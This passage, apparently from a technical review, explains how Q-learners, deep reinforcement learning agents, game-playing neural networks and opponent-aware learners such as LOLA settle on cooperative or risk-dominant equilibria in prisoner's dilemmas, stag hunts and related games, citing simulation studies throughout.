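The learning rate determines how many joint attempts at cooperation a pair of defectors needs before cooperating looks better than defecting. At a learning rate of 1, a single joint attempt raises the value of cooperating from 0 to 0.8. At a learning rate below 0.125, it raises that value to less than 0.1, and defecting still looks better.

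### What one round of memory adds

Players with one round of memory have 16 fixed strategies available. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) lists three that can form an equilibrium when both players use them: always defect, grim, and win-stay lose-shift. With one round of memory, grim cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round, even if both defected.

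The two cooperative strategies react very differently to mistakes. If one of two grim players defects by mistake, both defect until they happen to cooperate by mistake in the same round. If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both go back to cooperating.

How patient must players be for cooperation to make sense? With the payoffs 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, a player who betrays a grim partner gains T − R = 0.2 once and then gets P instead of R in every later round. Cooperating is worth R / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and betrayal is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

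δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22.

The coin-flip test for risk dominance sets a higher threshold. Grim earns R / (1 − δ) against grim and S + δP / (1 − δ) against a defector. Constant defection earns T + δP / (1 − δ) against grim and P / (1 − δ) against a defector. Grim has the higher total when R − P > (1 − δ)(T − S). Here that means 0.7 > 1 − δ, or δ > 0.30.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patient players because it punishes for only one round. A player who defects gains 0.2 now and loses R − P = 0.7 in the next round, so the strategy is an equilibrium only if the discount factor δ is above 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

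### Which equilibrium survives constant exploration

Meylahn and Schäfer keep both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant, since a program in a changing market would need to keep exploring. As a result, the learners switch between strategies indefinitely, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the learners spend on cooperative ones.

Their prediction rests on a simple argument about stability. A pair leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two value estimates in at least one situation. This is most likely in the situation where the two estimates are closest, so they compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under constant defection. Cooperation should dominate when its smallest gap is larger, which happens when

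δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

This follows from the same payoffs. When exploration is negligible, a player facing a constant defector loses P − S = 0.1 by cooperating once. A player facing win-stay, lose-shift after a round of mutual cooperation gains 0.2 by defecting but loses 0.7 one round later, so cooperating is better by 0.7δ − 0.2. This gap is the same after mutual defection and larger after the players make different moves. The two gaps are equal when 0.7δ − 0.2 = 0.1, or δ ≈ 0.43.

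At an exploration rate of 0.1, each learner makes the move it thinks is worse 5% of the time. This changes each part of the calculation:

- Against a partner who defects 95% of the time, defecting is better by 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.105.
- Under win-stay, lose-shift, the immediate gain from defecting is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195.
- Starting the next round after matching moves rather than different ones is worth 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.615 instead of 0.7, because the partner may slip again.
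- Cooperating raises the chance of matching the partner's move from 5% to 95%, so only 90% of that 0.615 counts.

The gap in favour of cooperating is now 0.5535δ − 0.195, which equals 0.105 when δ is 0.54. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the condition becomes 0.424δ − 0.19 = 0.11, which gives δ = 0.71.

| Exploration rate | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium above | Cooperation should dominate above |
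|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

When the exploration rate is above about 0.31, the formula gives a boundary above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. This resembles the critical temperature above which Boltzmann learners stop hunting stag.

The 0.43 in the first row is also a risk-dominance threshold. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift earns S and P in alternate rounds, while the defector earns T and P. Adding up the payoffs as we did for grim shows that win-stay, lose-shift is risk-dominant against constant defection when (1 + δ)(R − P) > T − S. This simplifies to the same condition as Meylahn and Schäfer's formula with no exploration. At discount factors between 0.29 and 0.43, memory makes cooperation an equilibrium, but the formula predicts that learners will mostly defect, even though cooperation has eight times the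 payoff of mutual defection.

### How well the boundary predicts

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten starting points for 200 million periods. They kept the learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2, because with much lower rates the starting point could still affect the result after that many periods.

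They scored the predictions with macro F1. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases that the formula predicts, and macro F1 is the average over the two outcomes. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and the score fell when they moved the boundary in either direction.

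The score depends heavily on what counts as cooperation, though. The formula did best, scoring about 0.95, at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, but it scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary, and on its cooperative side, one learner often cooperated while the other defected. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret the boundary as the point where defection stops dominating, which needn't be where full cooperation begins.

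The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula and hardly changed the scores, but it does affect how long a pair stays where it started. When Meylahn and Schäfer lowered both the learning rate and the exploration rate to 0.025, the score fell to 0.82. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) also simulated Q-learners with one round of memory, using rates between 0.01 and 0.1. Cooperation emerged only under stricter conditions than stochastic stability would imply.

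The grim strategy almost never appeared in Meylahn and Schäfer's runs. This makes sense under constant exploration, since players keep defecting by accident and two grim players rarely return to cooperation afterward.

### How learners can get from defection to cooperation

The stability argument covers how long learners should stay in an equilibrium, but not how they find it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift if their starting estimates are optimistic enough.

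Suppose the payoffs are again 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.6. Constant mutual defection is then worth 0.25, and constant mutual cooperation is worth 2. The learner begins with these estimates, and also prefers to defect after different moves:

| After | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mutual cooperation | 1.2 | 1.5 |

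Defecting starts with the higher value in every state, so both players defect. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 0.8 towards 0.25, and once it drops below 0.5, the value of cooperating in that state, both players cooperate. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two, which brings the value of defecting after mutual cooperation down towards 0.91. When it falls below 1.2, the value of cooperating in that state, both players keep cooperating and have reached win-stay, lose-shift. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started at 0.2 instead of 0.5, they would never have stopped defecting.

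This version of the proof assumes no exploration, but Bertrand and colleagues extend it to learners that explore, and they observe similar behaviour in deep Q-learners. However, their result covers self-play, in which both players use the same table of estimates. The players therefore always change strategy at the same moment, and without exploration neither ever cooperates alone. That removes most of the risk that makes cooperation hard for separate learners, so the proof is much better evidence about copies of one program than about programs that rival firms trained independently.

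### Does fading exploration create the collusion?

In many studies of algorithmic collusion, exploration fades to almost nothing during training. In the best-known one, which Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, Q-learners that could see past prices learned to charge high prices. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too and then gradually raised them again, which looked like a cartel punishing cheating.

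Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that fading exploration may produce much of this. As Meylahn and Schäfer summarise the objection, the apparent rewards and punishments could be accidents of an unfinished learning process. Xu and Zhao's theorem gives the objection some support, because it shows that without exploration, memoryless learners can get stuck at any price they both charge, even one that either would gain by undercutting. If exploration fades while two learners happen to be charging the same high price, they may never learn that a lower price would earn more.

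This can't be the whole explanation, because Meylahn and Schäfer's learners kept exploring and still spent most of their time on cooperative strategies in many settings. But the more they explored, the more patient they had to be to cooperate. An experiment in which exploration fades could therefore show lasting cooperation in games where learners that kept exploring would mostly defect.

### Q-learners compared with people

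*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 were fixed, while R (32, 40 or 48) and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95) varied. For each combination, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners with exploration that decreased over time. The data on people came from earlier experiments and new ones with 240 participants.

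With one round of memory and the standard training settings, people cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The learners did worst where cooperation was risky. With R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.75, grim is an equilibrium but is not risk-dominant. People cooperated 19% of the time and the learners never did. With R = 40 and the same discount factor, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the learners 0.35%.

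The choice of strategy may explain part of that second gap. People mostly used grim and tit-for-tat, while the learners that cooperated often used win-stay, lose-shift. With R = 40, grim is risk-dominant against constant defection once the discount factor exceeds 0.61. Win-stay, lose-shift would need a discount factor above 1.53, which is impossible. A discount factor of 0.75 is therefore high enough for the strategies people mostly used, but not for win-stay, lose-shift.

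The learners also found a strategy that people hardly ever use, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. It cooperates only after mutual defection, so two players using it alternate between cooperating and defecting together. It is never an equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting when the other cooperates. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at or above 5%, this strategy became less common but didn't disappear, and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. This supports part of the objection about fading exploration, but not the claim that fading exploration accounts for all the cooperation.

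The learners' strategies also depended on how they were paired. In the main experiment, the same two learners trained together throughout, while people met new partners. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the learners within larger groups, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim became the main cooperative strategy. People still cooperated more than the learners did. Another difference was that people started with a lifetime of experience with other people, whereas the learners started with nearly random estimates.

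Much more exploration during training helped the learners cooperate only when cooperation was already attractive. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random tries of each action in each situation from 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, the learners then cooperated more than people did, by 2 percentage points with R = 40 and 4 points with R = 48. But at a discount factor of 0.9 with R = 40, the learners' cooperation rate fell from about 40% to about 20%.

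Defection was more common at a low learning rate. In the games most favourable to cooperation, about 70% of learners always defected at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. This could be another case of more accurate estimates leading learners to the safe choice, because a slower learner averages over more experience and its estimates should be less noisy. Alternatively, the slow learners may not have explored enough to discover that cooperation earned higher rewards, since 20 tries at a learning rate of 0.05 move an estimate only 64% of the way to a fixed target, compared with 96% at a rate of 0.15.

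Longer memory made little difference on average. Compared with one round of memory, two rounds raised cooperation by about 1 percentage point and three rounds by about 0.2, while raising R from 32 to 48 added about 31 points. Three rounds is a short history compared with what a language model can read, but each extra round quadruples the number of rows in a table of estimates. In some settings, memory had a large effect, but the direction varied. With heavy exploration, R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, learners with two rounds of memory cooperated 14 points more than people, compared with 2 points more for learners with one. With R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.75, learners with one round of memory cooperated 41 points less than people, and those with two rounds cooperated 65 points less.

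## What larger neural networks learn to play

The Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept their estimates in a table. An agent that sees a picture of its surroundings needs a neural network. The size of that network limits which skills the agent can learn, and those skills can affect which equilibrium a pair of agents reaches.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested the effect of network size in two grid games. Each agent sees a colour window of 16 by 21 squares, encoded as 1,008 numbers, and picks one of eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing a beam or standing still. By default, its network has two hidden layers of 32 units each, or about 34,000 adjustable weights if every input number feeds every unit in the first layer.

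In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which give a reward of 1 each and grow back after a delay. An agent can temporarily remove its rival from the game by hitting it twice with a beam. Hitting the rival gives no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent firing as defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more in settings where apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

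In Wolfpack, two agents are wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met before hunting together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other before catching it.

Leibo and colleagues then compared two network sizes. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

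The paper's explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever policy is harder to carry out. An agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler, since a pack hunter has to take its partner's position into account. The payoffs R, S, T and P don't capture this difference. Both games can have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so a model based on payoffs alone would treat them as the same game.

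The comparison covers only two network sizes, so it can't show whether the trend continues in larger networks. Leibo and colleagues point out that fully efficient cooperation in Gathering also takes some coordination, because two peaceful agents can waste time heading for the same apple. A much larger network might learn both to aim and to share the apples better.

### How skill changes the payoffs

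A pair that hunts together more skilfully earns more from doing so, and this can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Larger networks may therefore hunt in packs more often without being biased toward the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose that in the running stag hunt, the reward for hunting stag together depends on how well the agents coordinate, while the other payoffs stay at 2, 1.5 and 0:

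| Average reward for hunting stag together | Share of stag hunters needed | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Hare is always better | Hare |
| 2.4 | 79% | Hare |
| 3 | 60% | Hare |
| 4 | 43% | Stag |

A pair of agents that catches the stag 60% of the time gets an average reward of 1.8. Hunting stag is then not an equilibrium, because each agent would do better hunting hare even if its partner were sure to hunt stag. If the pair always succeeds, the reward is 3 and hunting stag becomes an equilibrium. If even better teamwork could raise the reward to 4, stag would also be risk-dominant. A learner that always settled on the risk-dominant action would therefore switch from hare to stag as its network grew, without comparing the two equilibria.

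Skill at solo hunting has the opposite effect. If a larger network raised both hare payoffs by 20%, to 2.4 and 1.8, the share of stag hunters needed to make hunting stag the better choice would rise from 60% to 75%.

Measuring the payoffs R, S, T and P separately for each network size would show whether the larger network was playing a different game. But Leibo and colleagues compare sizes only by plotting how often agents fired or hunted alone, and these rates don't show which equilibrium the agents reached. The underlying games also varied. Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, which have only one equilibrium when played once. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, each player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

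In a grid world, a wolf that moves at random will seldom be near the prey when its partner makes the catch, so early play produces stag less often than a coin flip between stag and hare would. If the wolf were close enough 10% of the time, early experience would favour hunting alone even in the last row of the table, where stag is risk-dominant. In Gathering, a random agent fires on one step in eight, mostly at nothing, so it poses little threat to a peaceful rival. Starting from random play probably makes the easier policy more attractive in both games, although Leibo and colleagues didn't test this.

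### Patience and stored experience

Leibo and colleagues also varied the discount factor and the size of each agent's store of past experience. The three changes had different effects on defection:

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |

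In Gathering, patient agents defected more, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience makes cooperation possible. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. If a shot gains an agent an apple 25 steps later, that apple is worth 0.78 of an immediate one at the default discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.07 at 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because a single agent couldn't collect them all.

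These agents also couldn't deter aggression, because each one acted only on what it could currently see and so couldn't punish earlier attacks. Making such an agent more patient increases the weight it gives to delayed gains, but does little to increase the deterrent effect of retaliation.

The default store holds the last 100 episodes, and the larger one holds the last 1,000. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience with the other agent helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim, and that it gives wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

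### A billion random games

In a table of payoffs, an agent carries out either action just by choosing it, so differences in skill no longer matter. Condorelli and Furlan (2025), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, trained pairs of networks on such tables. Each network receives both players' payoffs in a random game and outputs a probability for each of its own actions. Its weights are then adjusted, and it moves on to new games. The same game almost never comes up twice, so the network has to learn a general rule for play.

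Each network learns by reducing its regret, which is what the best action would have earned against the partner's actual probabilities minus what the network earned. If two networks each hunt stag half the time in the running example, hare earns 1.75 and stag earns 1.5, so each network earns 1.625 and has a regret of 0.125. The training rule minimises the square of the regret, which moves each network towards its better action, and further when the regret is larger.

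Regret is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so two networks that always hunt hare have zero regret, even though each would earn twice as much if they both hunted stag. The training objective does not favour the better equilibrium over the safer one.

For games with two actions per player, Condorelli and Furlan gave each network eight hidden layers of 256 units, with 463,362 weights in total. For three actions, they doubled the width, which gave about 1.85 million weights. Each pair of networks trained on about a billion games and then played 131,072 new ones. About 13% of the new two-action games and 21% of the new three-action games had more than one equilibrium. For those games, they recorded which equilibrium was closest to the networks' choices.

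The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99% of the two-action games and 76% of the three-action games. But these totals include many games in which the same equilibrium is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. The games in which the two criteria disagree are a better test:

| Equilibrium chosen when the criteria disagree | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-dominant | 97.6% | 65.3% |
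| Payoff-dominant | 1.5% | 28.7% |
| Another equilibrium | 0.9% | 6.0% |

From the published shares, there were about 2,400 such games with two actions and 7,300 with three.

Risk dominance is harder to define with three actions. Condorelli and Furlan used Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, in which players start from a rough guess about each other's behaviour and gradually replace it with what the others actually do. The networks' lower score might mean that risk affects their choices less in larger games, or that this definition doesn't capture what they learned. They didn't simply switch to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which accounts for less than a third of their choices.

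The networks' play also changed little when payoffs changed in ways that don't affect which action is better, such as adding 10 to both rewards a player can get when its partner hunts stag. In two-action games, such changes moved the networks' action probabilities by less than 5 percentage points on average.

### Width, depth and training

Condorelli and Furlan tested the effect of size by halving and doubling the width of the two-action networks, which by their formula gives a range of about 117,000 to 1.84 million weights. They measured how much the resized networks' play differed from the original networks' play on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete switch to another action. In games with at least one pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises, the average difference was only 0.01. About one in seven of these games has two pure equilibria, so even if the whole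 difference came from networks switching equilibria, they could have switched in only about a tenth of the games with two. Pairing two networks with different architectures gave an equally small difference.

All these networks were big enough to play two-action games almost perfectly, so the test doesn't show what happens when a network is too small. Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games*, studied much smaller ones. His population had ten networks, one with no hidden layer and nine with one, two or three hidden layers of 5, 20 or 50 units. He matched them at random for a million rounds, with a new random game each time. After every game, each network moved towards the action that would have been best against its partner's.

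The table gives his results for three-action games with two pure equilibria, averaged here over the networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The last column covers games in which the risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria differ. It shows the share of pairs that reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, out of those that reached either one.

| Units per hidden layer | Reached a pure equilibrium | Reached the risk-dominant one | Risk-dominant share when the criteria disagree |
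|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 36% | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 39% | 26% | 59% |
| 20 | 42% | 30% | 64% |
| 50 | 44% | 30% | 64% |

In Spiliopoulos's simulation, larger networks reached the risk-dominant equilibrium more often, mainly because they coordinated more often on any equilibrium. Their preference for it over the payoff-dominant one rose only slightly and levelled off at 20 units, and depth made almost no difference to that preference. In games with three pure equilibria, the risk-dominant share stayed between 63% and 65% at every width. These small differences may not mean much, because Spiliopoulos ran the full simulation once and each network's results also depend on its partners.

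Size had a much larger effect on whether a network could predict its partner's action. In some of the games, the partner had an action that was best for it whatever the network did. The network without a hidden layer gave the best reply to that action 46% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest network. To predict the action and reply to it, a network has to use both players' payoffs.

Larger networks didn't consistently earn higher payoffs in games where coordination was the main problem. In two-action games with two pure equilibria, a network with three layers of only 5 units had the highest average payoff, 0.147. The largest network averaged 0.130 and the simplest 0.107, but three of the larger networks averaged less than the simplest.

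In a separate simulation, Spiliopoulos gave all ten agents his largest network, which has about 6,200 weights in three-action games. Condorelli and Furlan's three-action networks have about 300 times as many weights and played about 1,000 times as many games. In three-action games with a single pure equilibrium, their networks found that equilibrium 96% of the time, compared with 62% for the networks in a later published study by Spiliopoulos. Condorelli and Furlan attribute the difference to their greater computing power.

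The preference between equilibria changed far less. When risk dominance and payoff dominance favoured different equilibria and a pair reached one of the two, Spiliopoulos's largest networks reached the risk-dominant one about 65% of the time, compared with 69% for Condorelli and Furlan's. In two-action games, the shares were 84% and 98%. The comparison is rough because the studies define risk dominance differently for three actions, and Condorelli and Furlan's networks learned from the partner's exact probabilities rather than from a single move. Still, much more capacity and training made networks far better at finding an equilibrium without moving them towards the payoff-dominant one.

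### Why the networks choose the safe equilibrium

The most likely explanation is that the networks first learn to play against a partner whose choices look random. This is an inference, because neither study recorded which equilibrium the networks preferred at each stage of training.

At the start of training, a network's choices depend little on the game it is playing. Over many random games, its partner is about equally likely to play either action, so the best rule to learn first is the best reply to a partner that plays each action half the time. In the running stag hunt example, that reply is to hunt hare. Once both networks follow this rule, each faces a partner that hunts hare. Hunting hare is the best reply to that too, so neither network can gain by switching alone, however long training continues.

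Suppose each player replies to a partner who chooses each option half the time. If their replies don't match, one of them has to switch. In the Battle of the Sexes example, the first agent prefers to meet at A and the second at B. The first switches to B once its partner chooses A less than 40% of the time, and the second switches to A once its partner chooses A more than 67% of the time. If both start at 50%, the first switches after its partner has moved 10 percentage points, while the second would switch only after 17, so they should settle on B. Comparing these distances always gives the same answer as comparing the products of the players' losses, which is the general test for risk dominance.

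Several results fit this account. Condorelli and Furlan found that networks that couldn't see their partner's payoffs learned to play the best reply to a partner who plays at random. Spiliopoulos compared his networks' choices in three-action games with a set of simple rules. Early in training, the same rule fitted best. After somewhat more than 100,000 rounds, the best reply to a partner who follows that rule began to fit better. In the mixed population, the smallest networks stayed closest to the first rule and the larger ones to the second.

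In the running stag hunt example, each further step of this sophistication still leads learners to choose hare. Extra levels of reasoning didn't help Nax and Newton's players either.

The speed of early learning also fits. Condorelli and Furlan's networks started with an average regret of about 26% of the gap between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. It fell to about 2.5% within the first 250,000 games, less than a thousandth of the full training run. After that, regret in two-action games fell by a factor of only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training. The networks mostly learned to play pure equilibria in the early phase, so they probably also learned which one to choose then. Regret alone can't confirm this, because it is zero at both pure equilibria of a stag hunt. A direct test would save copies of the networks during training and have each copy play the same set of stag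 hunts.

The safe choice is also easy to compute. A network can find the best reply to an opponent who flips a coin by adding up its own payoffs for each action and picking the action with the larger sum. A network with no hidden layer can do this, since it computes weighted sums of its inputs. To pick the payoff-dominant equilibrium in an unfamiliar game, a network has to find which outcomes are equilibria and then compare their payoffs. A weighted sum can't do that, because it gives a payoff the same weight whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium.

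Larger networks learned the harder policy in Gathering and Wolfpack, where the harder skill earned an agent more reward. They need not learn the better equilibrium in the table games, because a network there gains nothing by switching to stag while its partner hunts hare. Extra capacity makes the network able to learn the better rule, but doesn't increase its reward for following that rule while its partner hunts hare.

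Programs that people write for such games can favour different equilibria than the neural networks do. Condorelli and Furlan describe a 2003 study by Reinhard Selten and colleagues in which groups of students wrote programs to play random three-action games, tested them against one another and revised them over five rounds. When a game had several pure equilibria, the programs favoured the one with the highest total payoff. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé, by contrast, evolved game-playing rules through random mutation and selection. In two-action games, these rules favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium, as the neural networks did.

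### Which games the networks trained on

The choice of training games may matter more than the size of the network. Condorelli and Furlan also trained two-action networks on only a quarter of all possible games and tested them on the rest. When that quarter included every kind of strategic situation, the networks played much like the original networks.

Another quarter left out most of the games with several equilibria and most of those whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise. Networks trained on it played badly overall, with an average regret of 21% of the payoff range. But their regret was only about 2% in the unfamiliar games with two pure equilibria, so they must usually have coordinated there. Their choices in these games still differed from the original networks' by an average of 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1. Failures to coordinate would have caused much more regret, so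 most of this difference probably comes from pairs that settled on the other equilibrium, which would mean they reversed the original networks' choice in roughly a third of these games.

Halving or doubling the network width could have changed the equilibrium in at most about a tenth of such games. The networks trained on the narrower set of games may have reached the other equilibrium by repeating behavior learned in training, rather than by selecting actions for their higher payoffs.

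In *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games*, Spiliopoulos (2015) trained each network on one of seven classes of two-action games, then had it play games from classes it had never seen. Networks cooperated more in new games if their earlier games had rewarded cooperation more than competition. Those trained on prisoner's dilemmas, zero-sum games, or games in which one player wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ earned less in every class he tested.

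Spiliopoulos distinguishes two ways a neural network can apply experience to a new game. In superficial transfer, it responds to payoffs that look like ones it has seen before, while in deep transfer it responds to the game's strategic structure, such as whether the players' interests conflict. Networks needed experience with a wide variety of games to learn deep transfer, but superficial transfer led to better outcomes in many classes of games.

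That could happen in a prisoner's dilemma. A network that identifies the game's structure will defect, since defecting always gives a higher reward. A network that has learned to cooperate in games that favour cooperation may cooperate in this one too, because the reward for mutual cooperation is similar. Two networks that cooperate for this reason would each get a higher reward than two that identify the structure and defect.

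## Learners that take the partner's learning into account

In the table games, a network gained nothing by hunting stag while its partner hunted hare, but this is true only if the partner's behaviour stays fixed. If both agents are learning, then when one hunts stag more often, the other has more reason to hunt stag too. A learner that takes this into account can prefer stag where an ordinary learner prefers hare.

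### The term an ordinary gradient leaves out

Let x be the probability that an agent hunts stag and y the probability that its partner does. In terms of the four payoffs, the agent's expected reward is

V(x, y) = P − (P − S)x + (T − P)y + Axy, where A = R − S − T + P.

An ordinary policy gradient measures how V changes with x while y stays fixed. This slope is Ay − (P − S), or 2.5y − 1.5 in the running stag hunt example. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual methods respond to the other agents' current strategies but ignore those agents' updates.

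Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA that includes the partner's next update. The agent maximises V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the step it expects its partner to take. If the partner follows an ordinary gradient with learning rate η, that step is η[Ax − (P − S)], which depends on x. The agent can therefore influence it. With δ as the agent's own learning rate, the LOLA update is

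Δx = δ[Ay − (P − S)] + δηA[Ax + (T − P)].

The first part is the ordinary gradient. The second part is the agent's effect on its partner's learning (ηA) times what the agent gains when its partner hunts stag more often (Ax + T − P).

### One update from inside the hare basin

Suppose both agents hunt stag 55% of the time, just below the 60% threshold, and both have a learning rate of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, each agent adjusts its probability of hunting stag directly.

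| | Ordinary gradient | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with the partner fixed | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Correction for the partner's learning | none | +0.469 |
| Total slope | −0.125 | +0.344 |
| Stag hunting after one update | 53.75% | 58.4% |

After a second LOLA update, both agents hunt stag 63% of the time. That is above the 60% threshold for ordinary gradient updates, which would then lead them to hunt stag every time. LOLA lowers the threshold to 44% and, if the agents take small steps, raises the share of starting points that lead to stag from 32% to 61%.

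One LOLA agent can be enough, even if its partner uses the ordinary gradient. The partner's rate of stag hunting falls from 55% to about 53% over two updates, then starts to rise because the LOLA agent is by then hunting stag more than 60% of the time.

The correction favours stag partly because a hare hunter gets 2 when its partner hunts stag but only 1.5 when its partner also hunts hare. If the reward for hunting hare alone were 1 instead of 2, an agent that hunted stag less than 14% of the time would get more reward on average if its partner hunted hare, and the correction would push both of them further towards hare.

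Predicting the partner's next step without trying to influence it doesn't help. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) analyse an older method of this kind, which they call LookAhead, in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. At 55%, a LookAhead agent expects its partner to drop to 53.75%, so its slope is −0.156, steeper than the ordinary −0.125. But the threshold stays at 60%, as it did for the clever players in the evolutionary models.

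### LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, A is zero, so the agent can't influence what its partner learns and LOLA's correction disappears. If the game is repeated and the agent can remember earlier rounds, it can influence its partner's learning by cooperating only after the partner has cooperated, which gives the partner a reason to learn to cooperate.

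Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a discount factor of 0.96 and agents that remembered only the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 they would get from constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 from constant mutual cooperation, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

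They also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named on the left:

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

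LOLA exploits ordinary learners in the sense that it earns more than they do. But an ordinary learner earns more against LOLA than against another ordinary learner, because the pair with LOLA defects less. The second-order agent, which looks further ahead, earns less than LOLA against both kinds of partner.

LOLA needs to know a lot about its partner. In the Coin Game, a grid world where an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour. *The challenge of hidden gifts* proposes a correction that doesn't require access to other agents' policies, provided that rewards can be split into collective and individual parts.

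### How LOLA fails

Two LOLA agents can make each other worse off, because each expects the other to give way. Letcher and colleagues show this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. If the riders push with forces x and y, their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary learners can settle wherever the forces add up to 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off. If both assume a learning rate of 0.1, the forces end up adding to 1.33. When the riders push equally, each has a loss of 0.44, compared with 0 for ordinary learners.

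One suspected cause was that LOLA agents wrongly treat each other as ordinary learners. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this by training update rules that correctly anticipate each other. Agents using these rules could still move away from good resting points in the tandem game, so the false assumption doesn't fully explain the problem.

The outcome also depends on the learning rate an agent assumes for its partner. If this rate is too low, the agent underestimates its influence and behaves much like an ordinary learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues found that every method they tried led to mutual defection at a low rate, while their own method reached nearly the best total payoff at a high one. But an agent that overestimates its influence can be reckless. In a game of chicken, high rates led the original approximate version of LOLA to crash,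 the worst outcome for both players, while a version that computed the partner's update exactly learned to swerve.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LOLA usually learned tit-for-tat when its policy was a table of five probabilities, but often learned to defect unconditionally when its policy was a neural network. Even with a table, changing how the parameters encoded the same set of policies was enough to prevent tit-for-tat.

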